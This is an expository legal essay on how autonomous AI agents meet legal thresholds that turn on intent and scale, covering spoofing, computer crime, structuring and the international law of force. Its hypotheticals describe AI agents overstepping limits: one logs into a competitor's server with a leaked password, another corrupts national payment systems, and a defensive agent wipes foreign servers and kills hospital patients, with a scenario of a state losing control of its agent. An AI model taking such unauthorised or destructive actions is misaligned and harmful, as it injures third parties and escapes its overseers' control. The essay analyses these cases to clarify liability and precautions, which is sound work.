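# How autonomous agents act near legal thresholds that depend on intent and scale

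## Legal lines drawn by intent and scale

Many legal rules set a numerical limit. A driver who passes a camera at 70 kilometres an hour in a 50 zone has broken the speed limit, whether the driver was late for work or had misread the sign. Other rules depend on why someone acted, on how much their acts came to in total, or on both. Examples include the international law of armed attack and the rules on market manipulation, computer crime and the splitting of cash deposits. These rules are harder to apply to AI agents, software systems that act towards a goal largely on their own, because an agent can take thousands of small actions while no person intends, or even notices, their combined effect.

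A threshold is the point at which conduct changes its legal category, for example from lawful trading to manipulation. Some thresholds are fixed numbers, such as a speed limit, but in a futures market the threshold can depend on a trader's intent. Suppose two traders each bid for 500 contracts and cancel two seconds later. The first wanted the contracts and changed her mind when the price moved. The second never wanted them and bid only to create a false appearance of demand. The exchange's records of the two bids look the same, but only the second trader was spoofing, which means bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. That definition comes from a US statute, and *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013) explains how the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the regulator of US futures markets, interprets it. During the consultation, the Futures Industry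 Association, a trade body, objected that many legitimate practices were objectively indistinguishable from the forbidden ones unless the regulator also had to prove an intent to manipulate. The CFTC refused to add that requirement and said it would judge whether a person intended to cancel from the market context and the person's pattern of trading.

In the law on force between states, whether an act counts as an armed attack can depend on its scale. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, ruling on a dispute between Nicaragua and the United States, distinguished the gravest uses of force, which count as armed attacks, from less grave ones. When a state sends armed bands across a border, the operation is an armed attack if its "scale and effects" would have made it one had regular troops carried it out. A "mere frontier incident" does not qualify. The court set no numerical threshold.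 The distinction matters because a state may use force in self-defence only in response to an armed attack. Other states may join in its defence only if it has declared that it was attacked and asked for their help.

### Four states of mind

The state of mind that a rule requires is called its mental element, or *mens rea*. Older criminal statutes described it with words such as "maliciously" or "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning, according to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*. The *Model Penal Code*, a template statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 for US legislatures to copy, replaced these words with four terms.

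A person acts with purpose when they consciously aim to cause a result, as when a boy throws a stone at a neighbour's window because he wants the glass to break. A person acts with knowledge when they are aware that the result is practically certain, whether or not they want it. A man who hurls a stone at a wasp on the pane knows that the window will break. Recklessness is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, as when a golfer realises that a bad shot could hit the window beyond the fence and swings anyway. A golfer who never thinks about the neighbour's house, when he should have, can be negligent. Ordinary carelessness is not enough for recklessness or negligence, because the golfer's disregard of the risk, or failure to see it, must be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved.

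The terms are ranked, and proof of a higher state satisfies a rule that requires a lower one, so a person who breaks a window on purpose is also guilty under a rule against breaking it recklessly. Where a statute names no state of mind, the *Model Penal Code* requires at least recklessness. Two other provisions matter for people who run software without monitoring it. Someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless that person actually believes the opposite. And a defendant normally need not know that the conduct was an offence, so a person can cross a legal threshold without knowing it exists. Some offences, usually including speeding, require no mental element at all. The Code allows these mainly for minor violations and for statutes whose drafters plainly meant liability to be absolute.

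Regulators do not always use the terms in the same sense. The CFTC treats conduct as reckless when it departs so far from ordinary care that it is hard to believe the actor was unaware of what he or she was doing. The Code's definition starts from the actor's state of mind, whereas the CFTC's allows an inference from how extreme the behaviour was. This difference matters when the behaviour is recorded in a machine's log and the person whose state of mind is at issue was not present.

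The required state of mind can also vary within a single section of a statute. The section of the US Commodity Exchange Act that bans spoofing also bans buying above the lowest available offer or selling below the highest available bid. The CFTC reads that ban as requiring no intent, though it says it does not mean to pursue a purely accidental one-off trade. The section also bans disorderly trading in the closing period, when the market sets its settlement price. For that violation the regulator must show at least recklessness, while spoofing requires more than recklessness.

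### Six rules compared

The rules that matter most for AI agents differ in whether they require a state of mind and whether they require an effect of a certain size.

| Rule | State of mind? | Size of effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Armed attack | None in the court's test | Yes: scale and effects beyond a frontier incident |
| Use of force between states | None in the court's test | Less than for an armed attack; no stated minimum |
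| Spoofing | Yes: intent to cancel before execution | No: one order can be enough |
| Price manipulation | Yes: specific intent to create an artificial price | Yes: an artificial price must exist |
| Unauthorised computer access | Yes: the access must be intentional | No, but size raises the penalty |
| Cash structuring | Yes: purpose of evading a report | No, but size raises the penalty |

The rule against price manipulation is the only one of the six that clearly requires both intent and scale. In a 2011 rule, the CFTC restated the test from earlier cases. The accused must have had the ability to influence prices, specifically intended a price that did not reflect legitimate supply and demand, and caused such a price. Recklessness is not enough, although it is under a companion rule against manipulation by fraud. If the scheme fails, the regulator can still charge an attempt, which requires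 only the intent and some overt act. A trader who moves the price a long way for ordinary commercial reasons has not manipulated it.

For computer crime and structuring, scale matters at sentencing. Under U.S. federal law, even a single login can be a crime if a person intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. The maximum sentence for a first offence is one year in prison, or five years if the information is worth more than $5,000 or the intruder acted for commercial gain or to further another crime or wrong.

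Structuring means splitting transactions to stay below a reporting limit. It differs from the other offences in this section because the small size of each transaction is the means of committing it. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* forbids it only when the purpose is to evade the report. A shopkeeper who deposits small sums because the shop takes in small sums does not break this law. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or up to ten if the structuring accompanies another federal offence or forms part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 within twelve months.

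The two international rules need more caution than the table can show. The court's test for an armed attack has no state-of-mind requirement, but the judges were not asked in 1986 whether a state could commit one by mistake, so the test leaves that question open.

### What AI agents change

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions with little or no human approval of each one. The lack of approval matters most for legal purposes. A system that reads an inbox, decides whom to answer and sends the replies is an agent in this sense, but a chatbot that drafts an email for its user to send is not. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) uses a fuller definition from a standard textbook, under which agents also persist over a long period and adapt to change. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) uses an older definition that includes the ability to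 interact with others.

Agents also act fast and in great numbers. The U.S. Code sets a higher penalty for recklessly damaging a computer after breaking into it when the victims' losses total at least $5,000 within a year, or when the damage reaches ten computers. An agent that took one action a second and caused two dollars of loss each time would reach $5,000 in about 42 minutes. If each action damaged a different computer, the agent would reach the tenth in ten seconds. A person checking the actions one at a time would see only a series of two-dollar losses.

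This difficulty is older than AI agents. When the CFTC proposed that traders should assess market conditions before placing orders, CME Group, which runs the largest US futures exchanges, replied that it was impractical to do this for each order when orders move in milliseconds. The CFTC kept the recommendation. Agents can fill in web forms, make purchases, write code and send correspondence at the same pace, and few institutions in these areas have had to consider the problem.

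Courts can judge a series of acts together. The *Model Penal Code* defines conduct to include, where relevant, a series of acts. But a large total is rarely enough on its own to establish a violation. On the CFTC's reading, a trader whose orders substantially move a settlement price breaks the rule on the closing period only if the trader also showed intentional or reckless disregard for orderly trading. An agent that acts at high volume can easily reach a size threshold, but the volume does not establish the required mental state.

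When several agents share a task, a separate problem is that the agent making a false statement may not have the evidence that it is false. Kolt describes a startup founder who hires AI agents instead of staff. One agent scrapes websites for market research, another searches patent databases for prototype ideas, and a third writes the revenue forecasts for investors. After the founder's first instructions, no human oversees them. Kolt asks whether the scraping respected the websites' terms of service, whether the prototype infringed anybody's patents, and whether the glowing forecasts were fraudulent misrepresentation. Suppose that the research agent's files contain clear signs that its sales figures are unreliable, and that the forecasting agent receives the figures without the files. The forecasts would then be false, but only the research agent would have the evidence, and the founder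 would have seen neither the forecasts nor the evidence. Campedelli expects systems of interacting agents to produce this sort of fraud and manipulation, sometimes without direct human intervention, and cites laboratory experiments and collusion between pricing algorithms as early cases.

A court can ask what a human trader meant by cancelling an order, but when an agent cancels one, perhaps nobody meant anything by that particular cancellation. Existing definitions offer little help. The "actor" in the *Model Penal Code* is a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association, and Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that concepts such as intent may not suit AI systems at all. That leaves the state of mind of the people who built the agent, deployed it or gave it a task. They usually had some lawful purpose, such as finding customers,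 but may well have been reckless or negligent about the means. Rules that accept recklessness can apply to them if they were reckless, but the rules on spoofing and structuring, which require a specific purpose, may not.

Companies have always acted in volume and divided their work, and a bank with ten thousand clerks also produces totals that no clerk intends. But a court can inquire into each clerk's state of mind, and each clerk can notice something odd and mention it to a colleague. The founder's startup has only one such person, who gave the instructions and then stopped watching.

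### Three separate questions

Suppose the founder's research agent logs in to a competitor's server with a password from a leaked file and copies a customer list. This raises three questions that have to be answered separately.

The login was unauthorised and yielded information, but it may not have been an offence, because the offence also requires intentional access and the founder may not have known that the server existed. Kolt and colleagues suggest that designers hold an AI system to the rules that would apply to a human actor. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act uses similar wording for certain risks, referring to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. By Kolt and colleagues' standard, the login is clearly a violation. The standard works less well for spoofing, where the same cancelled order is lawful or unlawful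 depending on the human trader's purpose, and someone would have to decide what counts as an equivalent in an AI system. Campedelli distinguishes deviant conduct, which departs from technical or social expectations, from unlawful conduct, which breaks any binding rule or contract, and from criminal conduct, which breaks the criminal law. An agent that ignores a website's terms of service may therefore act unlawfully without committing a crime.

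Whether the agent could have stayed clear of the legal threshold is an engineering question that depends on what information it had, whether its developers had trained it to refuse other people's passwords, and whether some control could block the login after the agent decided to attempt it. A check on a single action can catch the use of someone else's password. A limit on total losses is harder to enforce, because the agent, or a system watching it, must keep a running count across every action and every cooperating agent. Intent-based rules pose a different problem, since a developer can't measure how close an agent is to a purpose the way they can measure how close losses are to $5,000.

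Responsibility for what an agent does could fall on the developer that built it, the deployer that put it to work or the user who gave it the task. In a small startup, the founder may be both deployer and user. Kolt and colleagues separate the question of responsibility from the design of law-abiding systems. This separation makes sense because a developer might owe compensation for a rare violation by an agent that almost always obeys the law, while an agent with no safeguards might cause harm for which no existing rule makes anyone liable. The agent cannot be the defendant because it is not a legal person. Kolt adds that it is also difficult to hold the founder vicariously liable for an autonomous machine, as an employer is for an employee's wrongdoing.

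## Use of force and armed attack

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. Article 51 preserves their right to defend themselves, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice set a higher threshold for an armed attack than for a use of force.

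How a state may respond to a use of force depends on whether it amounts to an armed attack. Suppose one state's soldiers wreck an unmanned customs post across the border. They have probably used force, so their state has broken the UN Charter. But if the damage falls short of an armed attack, the neighbour may not shell their barracks in reply. *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024), a survey of how states interpret these rules, lists the neighbour's other options. It can take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats, which lawyers call retorsion. It can take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts meant to make the offender stop. In exceptional cases, it can plead that an otherwise unlawful act was the only way to protect an essential interest.

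The United States has long rejected the gap between a use of force and an armed attack. In its view, any illegal use of force can justify a forcible response if that response is necessary and proportionate. This view allows a victim to respond with force to small attacks, but it also means that a government that calls an incident a use of force accepts that the victim may be entitled to use force in return. Schmitt and Pakkam found no other state that has publicly taken this position on cyber operations, and they call it an outlier.

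Article 2(4) binds only states. An AI agent run by a company or a criminal gang cannot breach it unless the law treats the agent's conduct as a state's, a step called attribution. States disagree on whether a victim state could still treat such an agent's conduct as an armed attack. Brazil says only attacks attributable to a state trigger self-defence. France says much the same, though it invoked self-defence in Syria against the terrorist group ISIS, which it described as a quasi-state.

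### From troops to code

The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that the UN Charter's rules cover any use of force, "regardless of the weapons employed". UN expert groups that included all five permanent members of the Security Council agreed in 2013, 2015 and 2021 that the Charter applies to cyber operations, but did not explain how.

The fullest attempt at an explanation came from a group of international lawyers convened by the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn, after hostile cyber operations hit Estonia in 2007. Their *Tallinn Manual* appeared in 2013 and a broader edition, *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, in 2017. Neither binds any state, but many governments have borrowed from them. The court had used the phrase "scale and effects", which covers both quantity and kind, to identify an armed attack. The experts also applied it to the lower threshold,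 the use of force. In their view, a cyber operation is a use of force when its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one.

Cyber operations are fairly easy to compare with conventional force when they kill people or break things. Israel gives the example of hacking a railway network to make trains collide, and New Zealand gives the example of disabling a nuclear reactor's cooling. Estonia said in 2019 that operations which injure people or damage objects could amount to a use of force or an armed attack, according to CCDCOE's *Self defence*, a page that collects national positions. A US State Department lawyer said in 2012 that a cyber attack is a use of force if it does the physical damage that a bomb or missile would do.

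The best-known real case is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 and reportedly built by the United States and Israel. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* (Haataja, 2024), a study for the Australian Army, describes how it got into computers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, changed the setting that controls centrifuge speed, and made the system look normal to its operators. It damaged about 1,000 centrifuges. The plant's computers were not connected to the internet, so Stuxnet's makers could not steer it once it was inside, and it acted only on code they had written beforehand. Lawyers generally regard the operation as a use of force because it caused physical damage. It is less clear whether it was also an armed attack, and only some of the Tallinn experts thought so.

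That uncertainty is hard to remove because most states now use the same test for both use of force and armed attack, but require more for an armed attack. No one has quantified how much more. The test is also of little help when an operation causes no physical damage.

### A payments outage with no physical damage

Suppose an intelligence service tells an AI agent to put pressure on a neighbouring government, and the agent corrupts the software that clears card payments and bank transfers. For eleven days, cards fail, wages do not arrive and cash machines run out of cash. Nobody dies and no equipment is damaged. Engineers then restore everything from backups.

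The Tallinn experts listed factors for assessing cases like this and explained eight in detail. They expected these factors to influence governments' judgments, but did not present them as legal criteria. Severity matters most and is the only factor that can settle a case alone. Physical harm above a trivial minimum makes an operation a use of force, while mere inconvenience never does. Between those extremes, severity depends on the breadth, length and intensity of the disruption and the national interests at stake. An hour without card payments would be an inconvenience, but eleven days in which many people cannot buy food or fuel is much more serious, so severity suggests a use of force here without settling the question.

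Immediacy and directness also weigh toward treating the outage as a use of force. The corrupted software stops payments within minutes, which leaves no time to negotiate. Sanctions may take months to hurt, and they do so through the choices of many buyers and sellers. The bankruptcies that follow the outage are more like the effects of sanctions, so they would add less to the case for calling it a use of force.

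The agent also broke into a well-protected system in a single country, which the experts called invasiveness. This factor deserves little weight here, because spies do the same thing constantly and espionage is not a use of force. Measurability is whether the victim can put numbers on the harm, and a central bank can count failed transactions. State involvement is clear because an intelligence service ran the agent, but it would be weaker if the service had only tolerated a criminal group.

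Two factors weigh against classing the operation as a use of force. It had no military character, because neither the attacker nor the target was military. Economic pressure is also presumptively legal, meaning that no general rule forbids it. The states that drafted the Charter in 1945 considered and rejected including economic coercion in the ban on force. States rejected it again about 25 years later, when the General Assembly was drafting a declaration on friendly relations between states.

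The neighbour's lawyers could reasonably reply that a state imposing sanctions withholds its own trade, whereas this agent disabled another country's machinery, which is closer to sabotage. That distinguishes the outage from an ordinary sanction but does not show that it is comparable to a bombing. Six of the eight factors favour calling the outage a use of force, but the experts assigned no weights to them, so the count proves little. The experts also disagreed about a similar case, a cyber operation that crashes the New York Stock Exchange. Some refused to call it an armed attack because financial loss was not the right sort of damage, while others thought the catastrophic consequences were enough.

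Governments have not resolved the question either. Schmitt and Pakkam collected national positions up to early 2024, and those most relevant to the payments case differ as follows.

| State | Could it be a use of force? | Could it be an armed attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Yes, if sabotage of the banking system causes widespread economic effects and destabilisation | Possibly, if it severely disables critical infrastructure or state functions |
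| Netherlands | Cannot be ruled out if the financial impact is very serious | No international consensus without deaths or physical damage |
| Denmark | Cannot be ruled out if a failing financial system causes significant economic damage | Has not said that economic harm alone is enough |
| France | Yes, because every armed attack is a use of force | Yes, if the economic damage is considerable |
| Singapore | Yes, for the same reason | Possibly, if critical infrastructure is down for a long time |
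| Finland | Depends on the consequences | Needs further consideration |

France's position goes furthest, but even it may not cover the eleven-day outage, because it says that a loss of function may not qualify if the effects are limited or reversible. The engineers reversed the effects of this one. On the best reading of the states' positions, the neighbour could reasonably call the outage a use of force, but few states would support a claim that it had a right to respond with missiles. On the US view, the two claims could not be separated in this way.

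The African Union's 55 members adopted a common position in January 2024 that compares cyber operations with conventional acts of violence, and the European Union issued its own declaration later that year. O'Meara (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context*, cites both but still finds no consensus on how to assess scale and effects, and notes that most states have not published any view on cyber operations. O'Meara relied on the second edition of the *Tallinn Manual*, although CCDCOE began work on a third in 2021.

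### Whether a state can cross the line by accident

The court's test for an armed attack concerns effects, which people can observe without knowing what anyone intended. If only effects matter, a state might commit an armed attack through an autonomous system without anyone intending it.

The premise about effects is strongest for the lower threshold, the use of force. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, holds that only a state's act matters unless the rule in question requires a mental element. Article 2(4), which bans the use of force, mentions none, and lawyers do not generally read one into it. Haataja therefore concludes that a state breaks the ban if its autonomous cyber tool causes serious enough harm, even through a programming error or an unforeseen interaction with its surroundings. The rule against intervening in another state's affairs,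 however, requires an intent to coerce, so a purely accidental disruption does not breach it.

Some evidence suggests that intent does matter. Haataja notes that the court in *Nicaragua* associated armed force with coercion, which might imply a purpose. Governments also mention intent in their tests. Australia considers the "intended or reasonably expected" consequences of an operation, and France its "actual or intended effects". Because both tests use "or", a state can be at fault for harm that it intended but failed to cause, and it does not escape blame for actual harm by showing that it intended none. The United States lists the actor's intent as one factor among several, which leaves a state more room to argue that the harm was an accident.

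For armed attack, the premise is much less secure, mainly because of *Oil Platforms* (2003). US forces had destroyed Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, and the United States argued that it was defending itself after missile and mine strikes on shipping. The International Court rejected the defence. Among other things, the United States had not proved that the mine that struck the tanker *Bridgeton* was laid with the "specific intention" of harming that ship or other US vessels. The court also observed that the missile that hit another tanker, the *Sea Isle City*, was allegedly fired from too far away to have been aimed at that particular ship.

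A mine is a useful precedent for an AI agent because it does its damage after the people who laid it have left. The court asked what those people intended when they laid the mine, not when it exploded. On a broad reading, an armed attack therefore requires hostile intent at the time of deployment, and an agent sent out for a peaceful purpose could never commit one. On a narrower reading, the judges were only asking who the target was, since Iran was at war with Iraq and a mine in the Gulf might not have been meant for the United States. The narrower reading seems better, because the remark comes in a list of gaps in the American evidence and the court announced no general rule. Even this reading is a problem for the argument, because a country hit by a stray weapon may suffer terrible effects without being the target of an attack.

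Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity writing in March 2026, reads *Nicaragua* as holding that effects matter and intentions do not. That goes further than the passage he cites, in which the court used scale and effects to distinguish armed attacks from frontier incidents and did not discuss intention. Elsewhere in the 1986 judgment, the court treated motives as at least relevant when it said that it knew too little about certain cross-border incursions, including their "possible motivations", to decide easily whether they were armed attacks.

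How states treat stray weapons suggests, but does not prove, that intent matters in deciding what counts as an armed attack. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. NATO's secretary general said that it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile, fired at incoming Russian ones, and that nothing indicated a deliberate attack. Poland did not claim that Ukraine had committed an armed attack. The lack of intent may explain this, but so may the incident's small scale or Poland's good relations with Ukraine.

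The Tallinn experts disagreed about whether an armed attack requires intent. They considered a case in which a state's spying unexpectedly does serious damage to another state's computer infrastructure. Some would not call this an armed attack, though they accepted that the victim could take other measures against the harm. The majority thought that intent was irrelevant and only scale and effects counted. But they added that the victim's response must still be necessary, a requirement that would be hard to meet in such a case. All of them agreed that the lawfulness of the response would depend on whether the victim had reasonably believed that an armed attack was under way.

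Observation alone also can't always establish an operation's effects. A stopped power station is easy to see, but the experts counted all the reasonably foreseeable consequences of an operation, such as illness among people who drink from a sabotaged waterworks. To decide what was foreseeable, a court has to ask what a hypothetical competent operator would have known at the time of launch. And where a state wants to act before an attack occurs, there are no effects to observe. Australia allows this only against an attacker that is "clearly committed" to an armed attack. An agent that maps a power grid may leave the same traces whether its operators plan to spy or to sabotage, much as two cancelled bids in a futures market can look identical despite different intentions.

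Even when nobody intended the harm an autonomous system causes, someone intended at least to switch it on. Haataja treats autonomous cyber tools as instruments of the people who deploy them, using Stuxnet as an example. Stuxnet spread to computers in other countries but did no harm there, because it acted only on the configuration of machines used at Natanz. If it had activated elsewhere, Haataja argues, it would have been a use of force against those countries too. Haataja then imagines an "AI Stuxnet" that is given only the goal of disrupting the centrifuges and works out its own method. The legal analysis stays the same, but unintended harm becomes more likely because the designers cannot predict the method. In this example, the state meant to use force and hit more than its intended target. A state that meant only to spy or to defend its own network could argue much more convincingly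 that the harm was an accident.

Marques wants international law to rely on reasonable foreseeability instead of intention. A state that releases an AI-enabled tool into connected networks knows that the tool may spread or act in unintended ways, so the state should be responsible for the harm that predictably results. The same applies if an opponent corrupts the tool by a well-known technique, such as poisoning the data it learns from. Only a highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might relieve the state of responsibility. In *Model Penal Code* terms, this standard is closer to negligence than to recklessness, since it depends on what the state should have foreseen.

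Marques's standard is more lenient than Haataja's in one respect. If a bug that no reasonable test would have found causes a disaster abroad, the state has used force under Haataja's standard but may have a defence under Marques's. That defence depends largely on how precisely the state had to foresee the harm, which Marques does not specify. Almost any state could foresee that a self-spreading tool might damage some computer somewhere, but not which hospital or railway it would hit. Marques presents the move to foreseeability as a gradual shift, not as settled law.

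The argument mostly succeeds for the use of force. A state can violate Article 2(4) through an autonomous system without wanting the result, at least where it should have foreseen the risk. For armed attack, most of the Tallinn Manual experts support the argument, but *Oil Platforms* weighs against it, and no court has decided the point.

### A hospital in a third country

Suppose an AI agent guards State A's power grid. The agent finds an intruder in the control systems of several power stations. The traffic comes from servers in State C, but the intruder's methods resemble those of State B. Within forty seconds, the agent decides that State B is responsible and sends code that wipes the servers. A hospital in State C rents space on the same servers, so its intensive-care systems fail and two patients die.

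Haataja writes that a similar defensive system, called Chaos, would have to identify the attacker, both in fact and under the law of attribution, before it could lawfully use force. It would also have to judge whether the operation was an armed attack, whether force was necessary, and how much was proportionate. Programmers could encode some of this in advance. But Haataja doubts that they could encode the judgement that an incident is grave enough to count as an armed attack, because governments make that judgement partly on political and strategic grounds.

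State A's first obstacle is that the intruder has not yet damaged anything. France and Iran would say that the break-in violated State A's sovereignty, but that does not make it an armed attack. State A would have to argue that an attack was imminent. The traditional standard, from an American diplomatic letter of 1842, allows self-defence only when the need is "instant, overwhelming". Most of the Tallinn experts preferred a looser standard, under which a state may act at its last chance to defend itself effectively against an attacker that is clearly committed to attacking. The African Union's members regard the whole question as controversial. O'Meara points out that hackers often plant access for possible later use, which does not necessarily mean that an attack is coming. Forty seconds of network traffic would rarely be enough to tell whether one is.

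State A's position is stronger if the intruder has already wrecked turbines and killed engineers at three power stations and is moving on to a fourth. In this case, an armed attack is under way and State B is responsible for it. State A may defend itself, but necessity and proportionality still limit what its agent may do.

Necessity makes force a last resort. O'Meara explains that if State A can reliably stop the attack with passive defences, such as firewalls or software patches, neither a cyber nor a conventional use of force is necessary. The agent could have blocked all traffic from the servers, or disconnected the fourth power station from outside networks. Force must also be directed at the source of the attack. Traffic coming from State C does not show that State C, or even the owner of the servers, was involved. O'Meara notes that this requirement poses difficulties for any automated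 defence that does more than block.

Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, is more sympathetic to the defender. In a full-scale attack on a power grid, a country that delays by minutes could lose its critical infrastructure, and there may be no time to check whether the firewalls have held. Margulies would therefore give the victim a "margin of appreciation", or some deference to its judgement. He would not give the same deference to a state that has time to think. If officials have only found suspicious emails addressed to power-station staff, they can search the network and warn people before considering force.

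Speed is a weak argument for wiping the servers here, because an agent fast enough to trace and wipe a server is also fast enough to block it. If blocking would fail because the malicious code is already inside the power station and needs no further instructions, as with Stuxnet, then wiping a server abroad would fail too. The agent's action was necessary only if the intruder depended on those servers and could keep finding new routes from them faster than the agent could close them. This is possible, but State A would have to show that it happened.

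Proportionality limits the defender, State A, to the force it needs to halt State B's attack. That force does not have to match the attack in scale or use cyber means. O'Meara also counts wider damage, including harm to other states, and treats harm to civilians as the clearest sign of excess. Wiping whole servers to stop one program on them looks excessive even without considering the hospital. The agent also did not know what else the servers were running. O'Meara argues that if a tool's possible harm to civilians cannot be estimated, complying with proportionality may be impossible, in which case the tool is unlawful in those circumstances.

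Since the agent will act before any official can intervene, State A must do most of this work in advance. Margulies proposes four kinds of precaution. The state should map likely adversaries' networks beforehand, which might have revealed the hospital's systems. It should use a separate system to monitor the agent, which might have stopped the wipe. It should help to repair the damage afterwards, including in third countries, and regularly review the agent's performance. Margulies admits that a duty to take such care in self-defence is still emerging, but a state that can document its precautions can already more easily persuade others that it acted properly.

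None of this gives State A a defence against State C, which attacked nobody. Margulies would treat the unintended spill-over as an unlawful use of force against State C. Haataja's approach, which does not require intention, leads to the same result because two people died. It is harder to say whether State C has suffered an armed attack. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that sufficiently serious spill-over effects could amount to one, and they regarded deaths as serious enough. The court's exclusion of frontier incidents suggests a higher threshold, and *Oil Platforms* suggests that State C would have to show that it was the target.

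Whether the wipe was an armed attack may not matter much in practice if it was a single event. By the time State C's government understands what has happened, the damage is complete. If State A apologises and sends engineers, State C has nothing left to repel, so force would be unnecessary either way. The greater danger is that State C's own automatic defence strikes back at State A before either government knows that a hospital was involved. Haataja warns that such exchanges could escalate at machine speed.

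The dispute about intention would matter if State A lost control of its agent and could not stop it from wiping more servers in State C and causing more hospitals to fail. No one would intend this harm, but disabling the data centre in State A that runs the agent might be the only way to end it. On the Tallinn majority's view, State C could do so in self-defence. If an armed attack requires hostile intent, State C would have to rely on the plea of necessity instead, which may not permit force.

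## When many small acts count as one in international law

The wiping of the hospital's servers was a single serious event. AI agents can also cause hundreds of minor events, each too small for a foreign ministry to respond to. International lawyers have two doctrines for adding such events together. The general law of state responsibility recognises the composite act, a series of acts or omissions that is wrongful as a whole. In the law on the use of force, under the doctrine of accumulation of events, linked small attacks may together amount to an armed attack.

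Article 15 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility covers composite acts, in which a state breaches an obligation "through a series of actions or omissions defined in aggregate as wrongful". The articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them.

Suppose a trade agreement forbids systematic discrimination against foreign exporters, and a state's customs officers invent a reason to reject one foreign shipment every day. After the first rejection, nobody can tell whether the state is breaking the agreement. At some point, say the thirtieth rejection, there have been enough to amount to a breach. Article 15 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility then dates the breach back to the first rejection. The breach stands even if the officers planned to reject a hundred shipments and stopped at forty. The acts can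 also happen at the same time, so the acts of 400 software agents in the same second can form a series as easily as one official's acts on 400 mornings. The commission set no minimum number of acts, and the number needed depends on the wording and purpose of the obligation.

### Which obligations a series can breach

The commission read Article 15 narrowly in its commentary, as covering only wrongs that are systematic by definition, such as genocide, apartheid, crimes against humanity and systematic discrimination. It distinguished these from ordinary obligations that a state happens to breach many times. In *Ireland v. United Kingdom*, Ireland complained of a practice of ill-treating detainees in Northern Ireland. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that numerous connected breaches could form a practice, but held that the practice was not a further violation. Apartheid is different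 because the system is itself a wrong, separate from each act of discrimination.

On the broad reading, a state can breach any obligation through a series of acts. Roberto Ago, who once led the commission's work on state responsibility, thought that most wrongful acts of states probably resulted from a series of separate actions. Just Security's *Aggregating Illegality* (2026) defends this reading, noting that Article 15 names no class of obligations and that the commission offered its examples only as illustrations. Its main evidence is a set of decisions about rules whose definitions don't require systematic conduct. Investment tribunals and the Iran–US Claims Tribunal have found composite breaches in cases of creeping expropriation. For example, a government might raise the taxes on a foreign-owned mine, then cancel its export licence, then install its own manager. No single step takes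 the mine, but together they leave the owner with nothing. Other tribunals have applied the same reasoning to denial of justice, a state's failure to give foreigners a fair hearing in its courts.

The clearest decision concerns the *Duzgit Integrity*, a Maltese tanker that tried to transfer oil to another ship in the waters of São Tomé and Príncipe in March 2013 without permission. São Tomé detained the ship and its master, and the port authority imposed a modest fine, all of which the arbitrators considered lawful. But the customs office then demanded €1.08 million, a criminal court convicted the master, fined him €5 million and ordered the forfeiture of the ship and its cargo, and the state sold most of the oil. It released the tanker in late November. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Duzgit Integrity Arbitration (Malta v. São Tomé and Príncipe) Award on Reparation* (2019), the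 majority held that the "aggregate, cumulative effect" of these measures, rather than any individual act, had breached the duty to exercise sovereignty reasonably and proportionately.

The majority then had to choose a starting date, since the shipowner's losses grew every day. It chose 26 April 2013, when the customs office rejected an appeal and so passed up the first chance to correct the excess. Malta had claimed about $2.4 million in lost hire for the whole detention, and counting from 26 April reduced this to about $2 million.

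Kateka (2019), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Kateka on the Award on Reparation*, called the composite act a "convenient formula" for a date that the majority had failed to fix earlier. He would have judged each penalty separately. In his view, the drafting history limits Article 15 to wrongs that the obligation itself defines as composite, and the majority never established how many acts a breach required. He also insisted on a pattern of numerous, interconnected breaches that are identical or analogous.

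Kateka's point about the text is good, since "defined in aggregate" suggests an obligation that is itself about a total. His own test is less convincing. It comes from the commission's discussion of the Northern Ireland case, in which every act in the pattern was already a breach. If Article 15 required each act to be a breach, a series of individually lawful acts could never qualify.

An intermediate reading fits the decisions better. Some obligations depend on a quantity, such as how much of an owner's property a state has taken or how heavy its penalties are in total, so a tribunal has to add up the acts to apply them. Others, such as the ban on opening a diplomatic bag, apply fully to each act, so adding them up makes no difference. The commission's remark that the number of acts depends on the obligation supports this reading. The rule on armed attack belongs to the first group because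 its test is scale and effects.

### From needle pricks to cyber operations

The accumulation of events theory is older than Article 15. In the 1970s, Israel bombed bases of the Palestine Liberation Organization in Lebanon and argued that it was responding to a campaign of small attacks, even if none of them was an armed attack on its own. Lawyers called this the needle-prick theory, or *Nadelstichtaktik*. McLaughlin's *Deterring the Next Invasion*, which argues for applying the theory to cyber campaigns, reports that the UN Security Council refused to add the attacks together and found that Israel had violated international law. Portugal also relied on the theory before 1986, and Zambia was willing to rely on it.

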